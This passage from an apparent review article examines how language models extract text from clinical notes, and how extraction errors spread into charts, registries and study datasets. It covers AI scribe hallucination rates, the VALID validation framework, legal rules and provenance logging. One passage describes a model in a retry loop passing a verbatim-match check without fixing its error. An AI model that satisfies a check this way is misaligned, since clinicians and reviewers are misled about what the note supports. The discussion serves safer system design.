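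NEST's EFA scores are almost as high as CHyD's, even though NEST often copies fragments such as "to" or a full stop. EFA is therefore a poor measure of how useful a quotation is. In an example from an aviation text, NEST copied much of a sentence but got the number of aircraft wrong, which was 117 in the source.

CHyD's few failures seem to come from the switch between free writing and quoting. Language models sometimes have a single token for a bracket and the letter after it, such as "[S". If the model generates that token instead of a separate bracket, the software doesn't detect the start of a quotation and the model continues to write freely. Signé and colleagues suggest adding special tokens to mark the start and end of a quotation. In a fixed extraction form, the software could avoid the problem by turning on the constraint whenever it reaches the quotation field, without waiting for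 a bracket.

DistilBERT, an encoder model that labels the start and end of an answer, scored 0.988 on MESAQA because converting its tokens back into text sometimes changed the spacing or punctuation. Software that uses the labelled positions to copy characters from the original file would avoid this problem.

On MESAQA, CHyD took roughly three to four times as long as SEMQA. CHyD seems to slow down as the source gets longer. On a set of questions about aviation and space, adding four irrelevant passages to the correct one raised its average time with Llama 3.1 from 0.8 to 4.2 seconds, while SEMQA's rose from 0.6 to 0.8. A patient's full record can be far longer than five short passages, so a hospital would need to test the speed on its own notes. The hospital would also need to control each step of generation, which it can do with a model on its own computers but often not with a commercial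 service.

Writing quality fell only slightly. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer appears in the same order, fell by 0.006 to 0.034 on MESAQA. On the aviation questions, the constraint did not seem to make models quote much irrelevant text when the source contained no answer, which is a risk in principle. About a quarter of these questions had no answer, and CHyD and SEMQA were about equally good at recognising the unanswerable ones. Their accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

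### Rejecting an extraction and trying again

A developer who cannot control generation can let the model write freely, then check the output and send failures back to the model. *Generative artificial intelligence for automated data extraction from unstructured medical text* (Dao, Quesada and colleagues, 2025) used such a loop on notes about right heart catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to measure pressures. Each note could contain up to 39 values, recorded while the patient was breathing room air, extra oxygen or nitric oxide.

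One 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorted the text by breathing condition, and another extracted the numbers. Software then checked that the output had the right format, that the values were physiologically possible and that each one appeared in the original note. If a check failed, the model received a description of the error and tried again, up to twice.

Of 200 test notes, 15 failed on the first attempt. Retries corrected six, and the researchers excluded the other nine. If each attempt had independently failed at the initial rate of 7.5%, two retries would have left fewer than one failure. The errors were evidently concentrated in notes that were difficult for the models. Invented values were especially persistent, and retries resolved only one case in four.

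The output was completely accurate for 172 of the remaining 191 notes (90%), or 86% of the original 200. Precision was 99% and recall 85%, so missed values were more common than wrong ones. Seven notes still had a real value in the wrong field. Searching the note for the number cannot catch this error, and if the note contains many measurements, the search can also match an invented value by chance.

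An identical request will often produce the same mistake, so each retry should describe the error or add some randomness. When an answer was too long, Remaki and colleagues retried up to three times with stricter instructions, then restarted the whole process with a new random seed.

A model can also pass the check without fixing the error. If the software rejects "confirmed CHF" because the phrase is not in the note, the model may return "CHF", which does appear there. The new answer is an exact match but still states a diagnosis that the clinicians only suspected. The loop should therefore keep the rejected answers, so that a reviewer can see what the model first produced. It also needs a limit on retries, after which it leaves the field empty or asks a person.

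A simpler alternative is to discard failures without a retry. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a protocol for finding patients with an inherited connective tissue disorder, describes a plan to discard any extracted span that does not occur verbatim in the clinical note. The researchers also plan to use constrained decoding for the labels attached to each span, such as whether the note affirms or denies a finding. This limits the model to permitted labels, but it can still choose the wrong one. The researchers plan to analyse wrong labels on real text as a separate category of error.

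### Errors that survive exact copying

All the quotations in the following table occur in the invented note, so CHyD's constraint would allow every one of them.

| Request | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the clinicians withhold metoprolol? | "SOB x3d" | wrong passage |
| Which drugs is he taking? | "Metoprolol 25 mg BID" | cut before "held" |
| What diagnoses does he have? | "CHF" | cut after the question mark |
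| List all abnormal findings | "SOB x3d" | heart rate omitted |
| Does he have heart failure? | Yes: "?CHF, echo pending" | free text contradicts the quotation |

The design affects which errors are likely. CHyD can start a quotation at any token and end it after any later one, so it can easily separate a statement from its qualifier. Selecting whole lines prevents this when the qualifier is on the same line, but not when it is on the next one. Lines in the NICE guidelines that Ive and colleagues used averaged only about six words, so a single sentence could run over several lines.

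Software can repair some of these cuts by extending each quotation to the full sentence and adding the heading above it. In their 2025 study, Ive and colleagues put the section name in front of every line, which would also keep "diabetes" attached to "Family history" in a patient's note. The safest option is to put no free text around a quotation, or only fixed wording such as "The note states:". If the model has to write an explanation, a separate check is needed to confirm that the note supports it.

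Omissions are harder to repair because there is no quotation to extend. In one *SafeLLM* test, the question was when it is safe to discharge a patient with pain from a kidney stone. LINES returned a clear list of criteria, all copied from the guideline, but left out the size and position of the stone, which were in a separate table. The clinicians considered this omission minor because a doctor could easily look up the missing criteria, though the doctor would have to notice they were missing first.

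## Using extracted text in medical records and research data

Extracted text rarely stays with its source note. Software may store it in a patient's chart, another clinician may copy it, and researchers may include it in a study's data. At each step, fewer people have both access to the original note and a reason to read it.

### From the note to a study dataset

Suppose a model has to list the man's current drugs from the invented note and returns "takes metoprolol 25 mg twice a day":

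> 62 y/o M, SOB x3d, denies CP. Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48. ?CHF, echo pending.

The drug, dose and frequency are right, but his clinicians have withheld it. The error could then spread as follows.

| Place | Entry | Who could still detect the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | Current drugs: metoprolol 25 mg twice a day | the clinicians who withheld it, a nurse, a pharmacist or the patient |
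| Later note | "Continues metoprolol 25 mg BID" | a clinician who checks the record of doses given |
| Registry | Beta blocker: yes | hospital staff who can open the chart |
| Study dataset | Metoprolol = 1, heart rate = 48 | someone who can trace the row back to the hospital |

The error is most dangerous in the chart, where it could lead someone to give the man a drug that slows his heart further. It is also easiest to catch there, because the clinicians who withheld the drug may still be on duty, and a nurse who sees a heart rate of 48 should question the dose.

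If a doctor copies a drug list containing an extraction error into a note the following week, the error looks better supported, because it now appears in two places and a doctor has signed one of them. The incorrect entry will then pass a check that compares it with the later note. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, half of the text in residents' notes was copied.

A registry collects the same facts about many patients, often to compare hospitals or study a disease. Its form may have only a yes/no field for beta blockers, the class of drugs that includes metoprolol, so the registry doesn't keep the note's original wording. Hospital staff can still look it up, but registry staff usually can't.

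Even a careful researcher has little reason to doubt the entry once it is in a study dataset, because metoprolol often causes a slow heart rate and a row containing both looks plausible. But the error can bias the results. For example, suppose a dataset lists 1,000 patients who continued metoprolol despite a slow heart rate, but 100 of them had actually stopped. If complications occur in 10% of those who continued and 2% of those who stopped, the researchers will count 92 complications and report a rate of 9.2% instead of 10%, making continuing the drug look slightly safer than it is. Adding more patients won't remove this bias if the model misreads "held" equally often in their notes.

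### Which uses need the exact words

A researcher looking for candidates for a heart failure trial can work with paraphrases, because staff will read each chart before enrolling anyone. Paraphrase also suits explanations for patients and searches for notes on a particular subject. Paraphrase is riskier when someone will act on the extracted text without opening the note.

Rewording a dose can change how a reader understands it. For metoprolol, "25 mg twice a day" is a safe expansion of "25 mg BID". "50 mg a day" adds up to the same amount, but a reader could take it to mean the slow-release form, which patients usually take once a day. The extracted text has to preserve the drug, number, unit and frequency, along with whether the patient is taking the drug. The table of home medications in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* includes a drug's hold status, which would prevent errors about whether the patient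 is taking it if the model filled it in correctly.

Dose extraction is not yet reliable enough to use unchecked. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), the extracted doses matched experts' annotations more than 90% of the time on the researchers' own documents and 87% on 14 documents from four other institutions. AI scribes can also get the drug wrong. According to *Activated Not Audited* (2026), a report by the technology company IdemLabs, Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 approved scribe products in May 2026 and found that 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. That figure counts products, so it does not show how often each one made the mistake.

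An allergy entry needs the reaction as well as the drug's name. "Codeine: nausea" describes a common side effect, while "codeine: throat swelling" may be a reason never to give the drug again. If both become "codeine allergy", a doctor could needlessly avoid a useful painkiller or underestimate a serious risk. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* reports 99.8% accuracy for allergies, the highest of any section, but the key field for that section is only the allergen's name.

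Patients' statements are harder to paraphrase because the wording itself may be evidence. "I sometimes wish I wouldn't wake up" and "I am going to kill myself tonight" could both become "suicidal thoughts", but they call for different responses. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026), a tutorial on mental health notes, recommends that automatic clean-up change only the format of an output. Software may change "Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia", but should not shorten "simple schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia", because that merges two diagnoses. Verbatim extraction copies what the clinician wrote, which is in the patient's own words only if the note marks it as a quotation.

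Lawyers may need the exact text of a note even when it is wrong. A patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego learned from his notes that a clinic had recorded his appointment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* reports that the lawsuit also alleges that the chart wrongly stated that he had consented. A court considering these allegations would need to know exactly what the chart said, when the sentence was added, and whether a person or software wrote it, and a summary that corrected the sentence would remove the evidence.

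### Error rates in notes written by models

Two studies often cited on how frequently models add or omit clinical facts examined models that generated notes from conversations rather than extracting information from existing notes. They are still relevant because such notes enter the chart, and other systems later extract information from them.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

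Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors also judged that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. These percentages have different denominators, so counts per note are easier to compare. The notes averaged 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions each.

The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of the hallucinations (unsupported sentences) as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true when comparing a single hallucination with a single omission, but the notes contained more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84) because omissions were much more common.

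In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 list the facts in each transcript before writing the note. This prompt produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a prompt that went straight to the note. The two prompts differed in other ways too, but the one with the extra step also did worse than the original baseline. A list of extracted facts leaves out the surrounding conversation, so the model has to supply the connections between them itself.

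The other study took place in ordinary clinics. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits.

| Problem in the draft | Share of the 356 notes |
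|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 9.3% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm | 5.3% |

One of the errors that physicians rated most severe resembles the metoprolol example. A draft wrongly stated that a patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Another draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

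The 11.5% can't be compared directly with Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, because the first is a share of notes and the second is a share of sentences. As with the error rate that Pieces advertised, the unit matters. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' GPT-4 study averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about 35% of notes that long will contain at least one. The figure would be lower if errors cluster in the same notes. The physicians in the pilot probably missed some errors, because they usually relied on their memory of a visit a few hours earlier, while the doctors in the GPT-4 study had a transcript to check.

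### Errors in human data entry

Extracted data should be compared with what people would have entered, and people also make mistakes. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied prostate cancer patients at a German hospital that contributes to an international radiotherapy study. Staff had already entered up to 61 values per patient from the notes. A medical physicist checked the entries for ten patients and found that about 7.5% needed correction, most often the date of diagnosis or of a general fitness assessment.

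The model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to match 16.2% of the corrected values, about twice the human error rate. In 8.6% of cases, it gave a different specific value from the corrected data. That figure is close to the human error rate but not directly comparable, because the human rate also includes missing entries. Ten patients are too few for a precise comparison, and this is a small model from 2024.

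The model also found information that staff had overlooked. In the larger group used to develop the prompts, the researchers checked 24 cases where staff had left the date of the first fitness assessment blank and the model had supplied one. The notes contained the date in 23 of these cases, but the model's date was correct in only 14. The ten wrong dates would be much harder for a researcher to spot than blank fields.

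Trained specialists do better than staff entering data during routine care. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from an American heart registry. Two certified abstractors, whose job is to extract registry data from charts, independently answered 232 questions about 25 patients, where applicable. They agreed on about 98% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the older Claude Haiku 3.5 handling the simpler questions, exactly matched 87% of the final answers. Several of the authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study.

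Both abstractors could copy the same mistake from the chart, so their agreement doesn't prove they were accurate. The gap is still large, and its size depended heavily on the question. The models averaged 96% on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or experienced an event, but 62% on the four questions about when something happened. They could decline to answer when unsure, but did so for only 1% of answers overall and 5% of those about timing. A hospital could therefore let a model record drugs and events and have people record the dates, but it should not rely on the model to flag difficult cases.

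Registry labels are also an imperfect standard for judging a model that reads notes. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) describes a stroke registry whose staff used both written reports and structured tables, so some of their labels did not match the text of the reports. A model that reads only the report could faithfully answer "not stated" and still be marked wrong.

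The doctors who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* avoided this problem by comparing each extracted item with the discharge summary. Item accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies. It was 97.2% for drugs at discharge, so if errors were independent, a list of ten drugs would be entirely correct only about 75% of the time.

### The VALID framework for cancer data

Companies that build research datasets from millions of records cannot check every entry this way. Flatiron Health, which compiles data from American cancer clinics, has developed a method for judging a whole dataset. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, call it VALID and divide it into three parts:

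1. *Accuracy of each variable.* Experts extract the same information from a sample of charts, and the company compares the model's performance with theirs.
2. *Verification checks.* Software looks for contradictions and implausible values, such as a treatment that starts before the diagnosis.
3. *Replication.* Researchers repeat an analysis with the extracted data and compare the result with one from human-abstracted data or another trusted source.

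The framework also compares results between demographic groups to check for bias. Flatiron Health's *Ensuring reliability of curated EHR-derived data* (2026) lists *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* as the journal for the published version.

The last two parts matter because accurate variables can still make a poor dataset. Cohen (2025) explains in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that a date only a few days off can put events in the wrong order. If a patient's cancer spread on 10 May and treatment began on 12 May, recording the spread as 14 May makes treatment appear to come first. A researcher might then classify the drug as treatment for an earlier stage of the disease.

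In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World Dataset*, Ward, Qian and colleagues applied VALID to 373,524 patients. For the first diagnosis and its date, the model's F1 was 2.1% lower than the abstractors'. Median survival for patients who received one group of hormone-blocking drugs was 25.3 months in the model-extracted data and 24.4 months in the human-abstracted data. For another group of drugs, the figures were 15.8 and 15.9 months.

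This is good evidence that the dataset can support similar survival analyses, but weaker evidence that individual entries are faithful, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and many errors don't affect survival estimates. Replication is also least informative for new research questions, which have no trusted answer to compare against. All the authors work for Flatiron, so a replication by an outside team would be valuable.

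Researchers still learn things from patients' charts that they would miss in a summary of the dataset. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025), a team comparing research data with charts found that the extraction software was written as if every visit included vital signs, such as blood pressure. That flaw was in ordinary software, but the same kind of comparison could reveal a language model's tendencies.

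### What a clinician's review can catch

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to correct a draft before it enters the record. One physician at Mass General Brigham needed two to three minutes to check each AI summary and paste parts of it into the record, according to an article that the insurance agency Word & Brown reprinted in 2024. At that rate, checking would take a doctor with 20 visits a day between 40 minutes and an hour, though writing the notes from scratch might take longer.

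Physicians differ greatly in how much they edit draft notes. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words that a physician edited ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures, 14.9% had no edits. Some of these notes probably needed none, and a physician can read a draft carefully without changing it. But approval alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the note.

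*Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in *The Lancet*, argues that doctors will find it hard to resist AI notes that already seem complete. A finished draft gives doctors a version of the visit that they would otherwise have to recall for themselves. In the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught no more than a third of the errors planted in drafted messages, which suggests that the concern is justified. Reviewers of extracted data face a further difficulty because they may never have met the patient. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical researchers worried about how to tell whether a model was accurate enough without existing answers to compare it with. One thought that "a human would always have to double check".

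A link from each entry to its source passage should make that checking faster. In a small pilot by Matheson and colleagues, each question about a patient's history or risk factors had an average of 89 potentially relevant sources in the record. Reviewers are unlikely to read all of them to confirm one answer, but most could read a linked sentence.

The link also directs the reviewer's attention, so a hurried reviewer may not read past a highlight that stops before "held". An omitted fact has no link. A hospital could measure how much its links help by planting errors in drafts and having some clinicians review them with links and others without.

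### When the source is gone

A link to a source is useless if the source no longer exists. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (October 2024) reported that researchers had found Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, inserting whole sentences that nobody had spoken. In one transcript, it invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

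*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and roughly 38% of those were potentially harmful or misleading. The clips came from a research archive, not from medical consultations. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, which also occur when a doctor examines a patient or types.

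Researchers could measure this only because they had the recordings. Burke and Schellmann found that a medical tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper deleted the audio for "data safety reasons". Nabla estimated that clinicians had used the tool for 7 million visits. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told them, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Once the audio is gone, the transcript is the earliest source that anyone can check. If Whisper inserts "keep taking the metoprolol" into a transcript and a second model includes it in the note, a support check will show that the transcript fully supports the note. An extraction from the note will also pass, with an exact match and a working link. Each check only compares a document with the previous one, and no one can compare the transcript with the audio to find the error.

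There are good reasons to delete recordings of private conversations, and patients may have no right to them. A trial court in Washington state ruled that a clinic did not have to give a patient the recording of her visit, because the clinic used it for an "administrative purpose" (Henry, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). The American Medical Association supported the clinic and compared such recordings to a doctor's handwritten notes. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors can read their own rough notes and do not need them to check whether software invented something. A clinic could compromise by keeping every recording until the physician has signed the note. With patients' consent, it could keep a random sample for longer so that auditors can estimate the error rate.

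The original note normally stays in the hospital's records, so extracted text can usually be checked against it. A research team can still lose access to the source, for example if it stores only the extracted fields or deletes the identifiers that link those fields to the notes.

### Rules on accuracy and traceability

The law covers parts of the process of turning clinical notes into a dataset, and different rules can apply to the same statement at different stages. In the United States, companies can use data from health records to support applications for new drugs. In nonbinding guidance issued in 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that they describe any AI used to extract the data, including its assumptions and how they validated it.

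21 CFR Part 11, a binding FDA regulation, requires electronic records in regulated research to have a time-stamped log of changes that does not obscure earlier entries. Flatiron has tested the software its human abstractors use against the principles of Part 11, according to *Real-world study of overall survival with palbociclib plus aromatase inhibitor*. However, the FDA does not intend to assess hospitals' own record systems against the regulation, so the log may begin only after the data leave the hospital.

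In *Enhancing Real-World Data (RWD) Quality*, Su, Paulus and colleagues describe applying the European Medicines Agency's Data Quality Framework to an American cancer database, along with an initiative led by the FDA.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct mistakes when a patient points them out. They must also tell anyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. American patients can request an amendment under the federal privacy rules known as HIPAA. These rights do not cover data that can no longer be linked to a person. If the man in the example had his chart corrected, the hospital might have to inform another clinic, but the row in an anonymous study dataset could stay wrong.

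Unfaithful extraction can also create legal risk when the extracted text is used for billing. Parsons Behle's *Charting with AI* warns that documentation errors may lead to liability under the False Claims Act, an American law against false claims to government programmes such as Medicare. Prosecutors do not have to prove intentional fraud, because "reckless disregard" for the truth is enough. A clinic that billed for heart failure when its notes contained only "?CHF" could defend itself better if it could show how the diagnosis entered the claim and who had checked it.

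### What to store with each extracted item

None of these rules requires a hospital to record the position of every extracted phrase, but doing so would be prudent. For the man's metoprolol, a correct and traceable entry could contain the following.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | identifier, author, date and version of the note |
| Position | characters 31–66 |
| Exact passage | "Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48." |
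| Extracted value | metoprolol 25 mg twice a day, on hold |
| Type of text | normalised |
| Model | name, exact version and settings |
| Instructions | version of the prompt and of the output form |
| Checks | passage found in the note; support check passed |
| Review | reviewer, time and any edits |
| Destinations | registry submissions and datasets that include the entry |

The version of the note matters because edits shift character positions. If a clinician adds a line at the top, characters 31–66 will contain different words. Storing the passage as well lets software detect the change and search for the new position. Pointer selection gives software the position directly, whereas other designs have to search for it after the model answers.

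Each piece of extracted text could be labelled "quoted", "normalised", "paraphrased" or "inferred". Software should assign "quoted" only after finding an exact match. The label determines how the interface should display the text. For example, "Metoprolol 25 mg twice a day, on hold" is faithful but not verbatim, so it should not appear in quotation marks.

Recording details about the model lets a research team investigate patterns of errors. Saha and Edgcomb recommend documenting the model version, any compression of the model to save memory, the hardware, the text generation settings, and how the system handles errors. Chen, He and colleagues would also log the versions of the prompt and output form, the results of automatic checks, and every human edit. They recommend storing each correction separately and linking it to the original passage, so later readers can see both versions. If a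 team discovers that the model often missed the word "held" when using one prompt, it can find every entry produced with that prompt. The team should also keep the outputs, because a company may withdraw the model, making the run impossible to repeat.

Keeping everything has drawbacks. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* notes that one recorded visit can produce audio, a transcript, a summary, a draft note and system logs, each with its own privacy and disclosure risks. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn warns that retaining too much can create problems in a lawsuit. Shah would put clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, apply a retention policy to drafts, and keep system logs separately. The table could be divided the same way, with the value, its passage and its type visible in the chart, and the technical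 details in a log that auditors can open.

The list of destinations is the part a hospital is most likely to neglect, because nobody needs it until something goes wrong. When the man's clinicians notice that his chart wrongly lists metoprolol as a current drug, they can correct it in seconds. With the list, the hospital can also send the correction to the registry and ask the researchers to update their dataset, if someone has kept the key linking the row to the patient.
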